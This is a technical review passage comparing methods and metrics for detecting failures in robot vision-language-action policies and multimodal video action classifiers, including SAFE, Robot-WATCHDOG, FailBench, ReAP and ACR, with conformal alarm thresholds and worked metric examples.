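*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network that takes a VLA's internal features and outputs a failure score at each step. A higher score means failure is more likely, the reverse of a confidence score. SAFE-MLP adds a value between 0 and 1 at every step, so its score only rises. SAFE-LSTM carries information forward from earlier steps and keeps its score between 0 and 1. Both learn from the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to mark when a training run went wrong.

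The researchers evaluate whole runs by computing failure AUROC from each run's highest score, because one high score is enough to set off an alarm.

They set an alarm threshold and report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. They also report average detection time, which is how far into a failed run the first alarm comes, as a share of the run's length, averaged over all failed runs. A missed failure counts as 1. If the first alarm comes at step 40 in one failed 200-step run and at step 100 in another, and a third has no alarm, the average is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.57.

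### Alarm thresholds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold from successful runs alone. Suppose a team has computed the average failure score at each step from one set of successful runs and has 19 other successful runs. For each of the 19, the team finds the most that the score rose above the average at any step. The threshold at each step is the average for that step plus the 18th-smallest of these 19 amounts.

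If a new successful run is of the same kind as the 19, its largest rise is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 runs are ranked by largest rise. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the false alarm rate is at most 10%. The team chooses this limit, called α, in advance. SAFE's version also lets the margin above the average vary over the run.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the detector catches. It holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, its false alarm rate stayed close to the guaranteed rate in two of five settings but exceeded it in the other three.

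### What SAFE achieved on new tasks

LIBERO-10 has ten long simulated tasks with 50 runs each, and the researchers held out three tasks. SimplerEnv has four tasks for each of two simulated robots, and they held out one task per robot. On a real Franka arm, they recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks.

The researchers compared SAFE with 17 baselines. Some use the probabilities of the VLA's output tokens, and others measure how far its features lie from those of stored runs. RND and LogpZO train networks to model the features. Several more sample ten actions at each step and measure how much the actions differ. This sampling made one VLA 2.2 times slower, so the researchers left these baselines out of the real-robot test. STAC measures whether consecutive plans match where they overlap. The table gives failure AUROC on held-out tasks, as a percentage.

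| VLA and setting | Nearest stored features (cosine) | Best baseline | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 84.6 | 85.3 (STAC) | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 70.3 | 75.2 (gripper disagreement) | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 71.3 | 74.7 (LogpZO) | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 59.5 | 60.3 (nearest features, Euclidean) | 58.7 | 64.2 |

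Gu and colleagues report that SAFE beats the best baseline by 4 to 5 points on average in simulation. Most of that gain comes from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO-10 settings, SAFE-MLP beats cosine distance by less than one point on average, and the results vary a lot depending on which tasks are held out.

On a real robot arm, SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 86.8% on familiar tasks but only 64.2% on new ones. The first figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the detector's settings on the same runs.

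### When a run's length gives away the answer

The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoid this in their AUROC tests by cutting every run to the length of the shortest run of the same task. The drawback is that mistakes after the cut-off can't affect the score.

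The problem is easy to reproduce. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a score based only on the number of steps, which reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 of their validation splits. Another simple monitor, which counts the steps since the arm last moved appreciably, dropped from an AUROC of 0.979 to 0.637 when they used only the early part of each run.

Very early alarms also need careful interpretation. In one LIBERO test, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Little can have gone wrong by then, so the detector was probably responding to tasks or starting positions that the VLA handles badly. That is useful, but it's different from detecting an error during the task, such as a dropped pot.

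### Robot-WATCHDOG: one label per step

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) labels every step as normal or failing. Its detectors track the objects in the scene and learn only from successful demonstrations. TPC measures how far each object strays from its path in the demonstrations and checks whether objects still move together as they should. GnnT is a network that predicts where the objects will go next and treats a large prediction error as a sign of failure.

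The tests use four of the ten tasks in BotFails, a public dataset from the same group, and two new tasks, setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. The main metrics are the area under the precision-recall curve and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are failing, and recall is the share of failing steps that the detector flags. A random score gets an area equal to the share of failing steps, between 0.19 and 0.32 here. With TP and FP for correct and false alarms, and TN and FN for correct and wrong silences,

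MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones. The table shows the MCC with the best single threshold, chosen on the test data, and with a conformal threshold.

| Method | BotFails: area | Best MCC | Conformal MCC | New tasks: area | Best MCC | Conformal MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
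| GnnT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| AP-Fréchet | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| LogpZO | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

AP-Fréchet compares the shape of each object's path with those in the demonstrations. Its score drifts over a run, so it performs worse with a single threshold, but the conformal threshold changes over time and accounts for the drift. With that threshold, AP-Fréchet beats GnnT on both datasets and nearly ties with TPC on the new tasks.

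Rolland and colleagues report that the strongest baseline has a conformal MCC of only 0.22 on BotFails and 0.33 on the new tasks. These figures cover only what they call online baselines, which exclude AP-Fréchet because it rescales each path by its total length, which is unknown until the run ends. The exclusion is reasonable for a live monitor, but a reader who saw only the headline figures would overestimate TPC's lead.

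Robot-WATCHDOG's choice of α is more surprising. Its conformal results average over values from 0.80 to 0.95, which nominally allows a false alarm at some point in 80% to 95% of successful runs. Gu and colleagues used 0.15 when they compared SAFE's alarms with human judgements. Even at α = 0.99, the Robot-WATCHDOG detectors flagged only 10% to 15% of normal steps, so a detector can score well on individual steps and still interrupt most successful runs.

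### One detector under both protocols

Suppose a robot makes two runs of ten steps each. In one run it drops a cup at step 6, so steps 6 to 10 count as failing. The other run succeeds. The alarm threshold is 0.5.

Detector A gives the failed run a score of 0.9 at step 2 and 0.1 at every other step, and gives the successful run 0.2 throughout. Detector B gives the failed run 0.1 until the drop and 0.8 from then on. It gives the successful run 0.1 except for one spike of 0.9.

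| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of whole runs, from the highest score | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Detection time | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Precision-recall area over steps | 0.25 (chance) | 0.83 |
| MCC over steps | −0.13 | 0.88 |

A looks perfect and B looks useless under SAFE's protocol, but scoring against step labels reverses the order. If an alarm stops the robot, A is better because it prevents the drop and doesn't interrupt the successful run. In that case, anything a detector would have output after its first alarm doesn't matter. If the aim is to find the faulty part of a recording, B is clearly better, and A's only alarm is in the wrong place.

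### How far shared benchmarks have settled a protocol

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest shared benchmark, but it does not test timing. It combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and tests 13 vision-language models on whether each attempt succeeded. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts actually touch. Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model.

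Every model in FailBench assesses a finished recording, so the benchmark can test failure detection after an attempt ends but not during it. FailBench includes part of BotFails, but its single verdict for each attempt can't be compared with Robot-WATCHDOG's verdicts on individual steps.

Live monitors have converged on some habits. Many studies use LIBERO, set thresholds on successful runs, and report balanced accuracy and detection time. These two metrics can disagree, as Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) found in *ReAP* when they reran several methods on LIBERO-10. Their main metric, time-weighted accuracy, combines the two:

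time-weighted accuracy = ½ × (average over failed runs of the share remaining at the first alarm + share of successful runs without an alarm)

A missed failure contributes zero. A detector that caught every failure halfway through, with no false alarms, would score 0.75.

| Method, with OpenVLA | Time-weighted accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
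| SAFE-MLP | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| RND | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| FIPER | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

FIPER, which combines measures of how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the actions are, is the most accurate of the four and the slowest. Early detection alone can also be misleading. With a different VLA, Diff-DAgger raised the earliest alarms, at 0.16, but its balanced accuracy was 0.53, close to chance.

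Researchers also disagree about which event an alarm should precede. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines alarm time as the first step at which the score reaches the threshold, so a missed failure has no alarm time unless researchers add a rule like SAFE's. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) measures alarm times relative to when a human operator stopped the robot. On a stove task, its best monitor among those fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator did, and raised one false alarm in eight successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.84, but the 95% interval was wide (0.64 to 1.00) because there were so few runs.

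An alarm is in time if something can still be done. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this directly by restoring a simulator to saved points in each run and trying different responses. Of 66 failed runs by one VLA, 14 contained a point from which carrying on had a good chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery movement as an option raised this to 34. How late an alarm can come therefore depends on the response available, which a test of the detector alone can't account for.

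They also calculated whether acting on alarms was worth the cost. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and of a typical successful run at 0.1. Stopping a failed run at its first step saves about 0.23, while a false alarm adds roughly the cost of a reset and another attempt. Since only about one run in eight failed, even a monitor that caught every failure would be worth acting on only if it raised false alarms on at most 2% to 3.3% of successful runs. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on detection and timing, but none of 15 comparisons showed that stopping and resetting on their alarms cost less than never intervening.

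This result depends on the set-up. All the failures were simulated timeouts, so nothing broke. Where a monitor could prevent damage, more false alarms could easily be justified. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found that a SAFE-style monitor reduced costs in three of six tests on weakened VLAs, which failed more often. Their calculation needs only ordinary run logs and a cost for each outcome, so other studies could report it with little extra work.

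### Action recognition in video

Testing is usually simpler in video recognition than in robotics, because a classifier receives a whole clip, names the action in it and gives one confidence score, without having to decide when to raise an alarm.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied classifiers that combine video with optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. They noticed that when such a classifier is wrong, its combined confidence is often lower than the confidence it would have from video or flow alone. Their method, ACR, penalises this during training:

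penalty = ½ × [max(0, video confidence − combined confidence) + max(0, flow confidence − combined confidence)]

When the confidence is 0.8 for video, 0.5 for flow and 0.6 for the combination, ACR's penalty is 0.1. ACR also creates artificial outliers by swapping parts of the video and flow features, and trains the classifier to assign these outliers partly to an extra class. At test time, the confidence score comes from an ordinary softmax over the original classes.

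The four datasets come from MultiOOD, a benchmark for OOD detection with several kinds of input. The ten baselines include methods applied to an ordinary classifier (softmax, maximum logit, entropy and DOCTOR) and training methods such as Mixup and OpenMix, which blend training examples. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000, and AUROC and accuracy as percentages.

| Dataset | AURC: softmax | AURC: best other baseline | AURC: ACR | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: ACR | Accuracy: softmax | Accuracy: ACR |
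|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 29.6 | 24.2 (OpenMix) | 20.0 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 115.0 | 105.3 (RegMixup) | 103.3 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| HAC | 42.9 | 34.1 (Mixup) | 27.4 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 84.9 |
| Kinetics-600 | 46.3 | 46.4 (DOCTOR) | 41.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 | 81.5 |

ACR had the best AURC on all four datasets, but part of its advantage comes from making fewer errors. On HAC, the accuracies and AUROCs imply an AUGRC (also multiplied by 1,000) of 31.8 for softmax and 22.4 for ACR. ACR's higher accuracy alone, without better ranking, would have lowered softmax's AUGRC to 25.2. The percentages imply that the HAC test set has 218 clips, so ACR classified only six more clips correctly than softmax.

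On HAC, as with Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10, a better system has a worse AURC. A2D, a training method designed for OOD detection, had higher accuracy than the ordinary classifier with softmax (83.9% against 82.1%) and a slightly higher AUROC (89.8% against 89.3%), but its AURC was worse (45.9 against 42.9). Its implied AUGRC was better (26.7 against 31.8). In such a small test set, a few very confident errors are probably enough to make AURC worse in this way.

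Later researchers can reuse MultiOOD's datasets as a common source of clips and test one classifier on both its own errors and outliers. Liu, Dong and colleagues did this with HMDB51 as the familiar data, and ACR also improved outlier detection on average. But published MultiOOD scores measure outlier detection, so they can't be compared with ACR's failure-detection results.

Results also depend on the networks that process the video and flow. When the researchers switched to two older networks on HMDB51, ACR's AURC rose from 20.0 to 27.7, and its lead over softmax shrank from 9.6 to 4.0.
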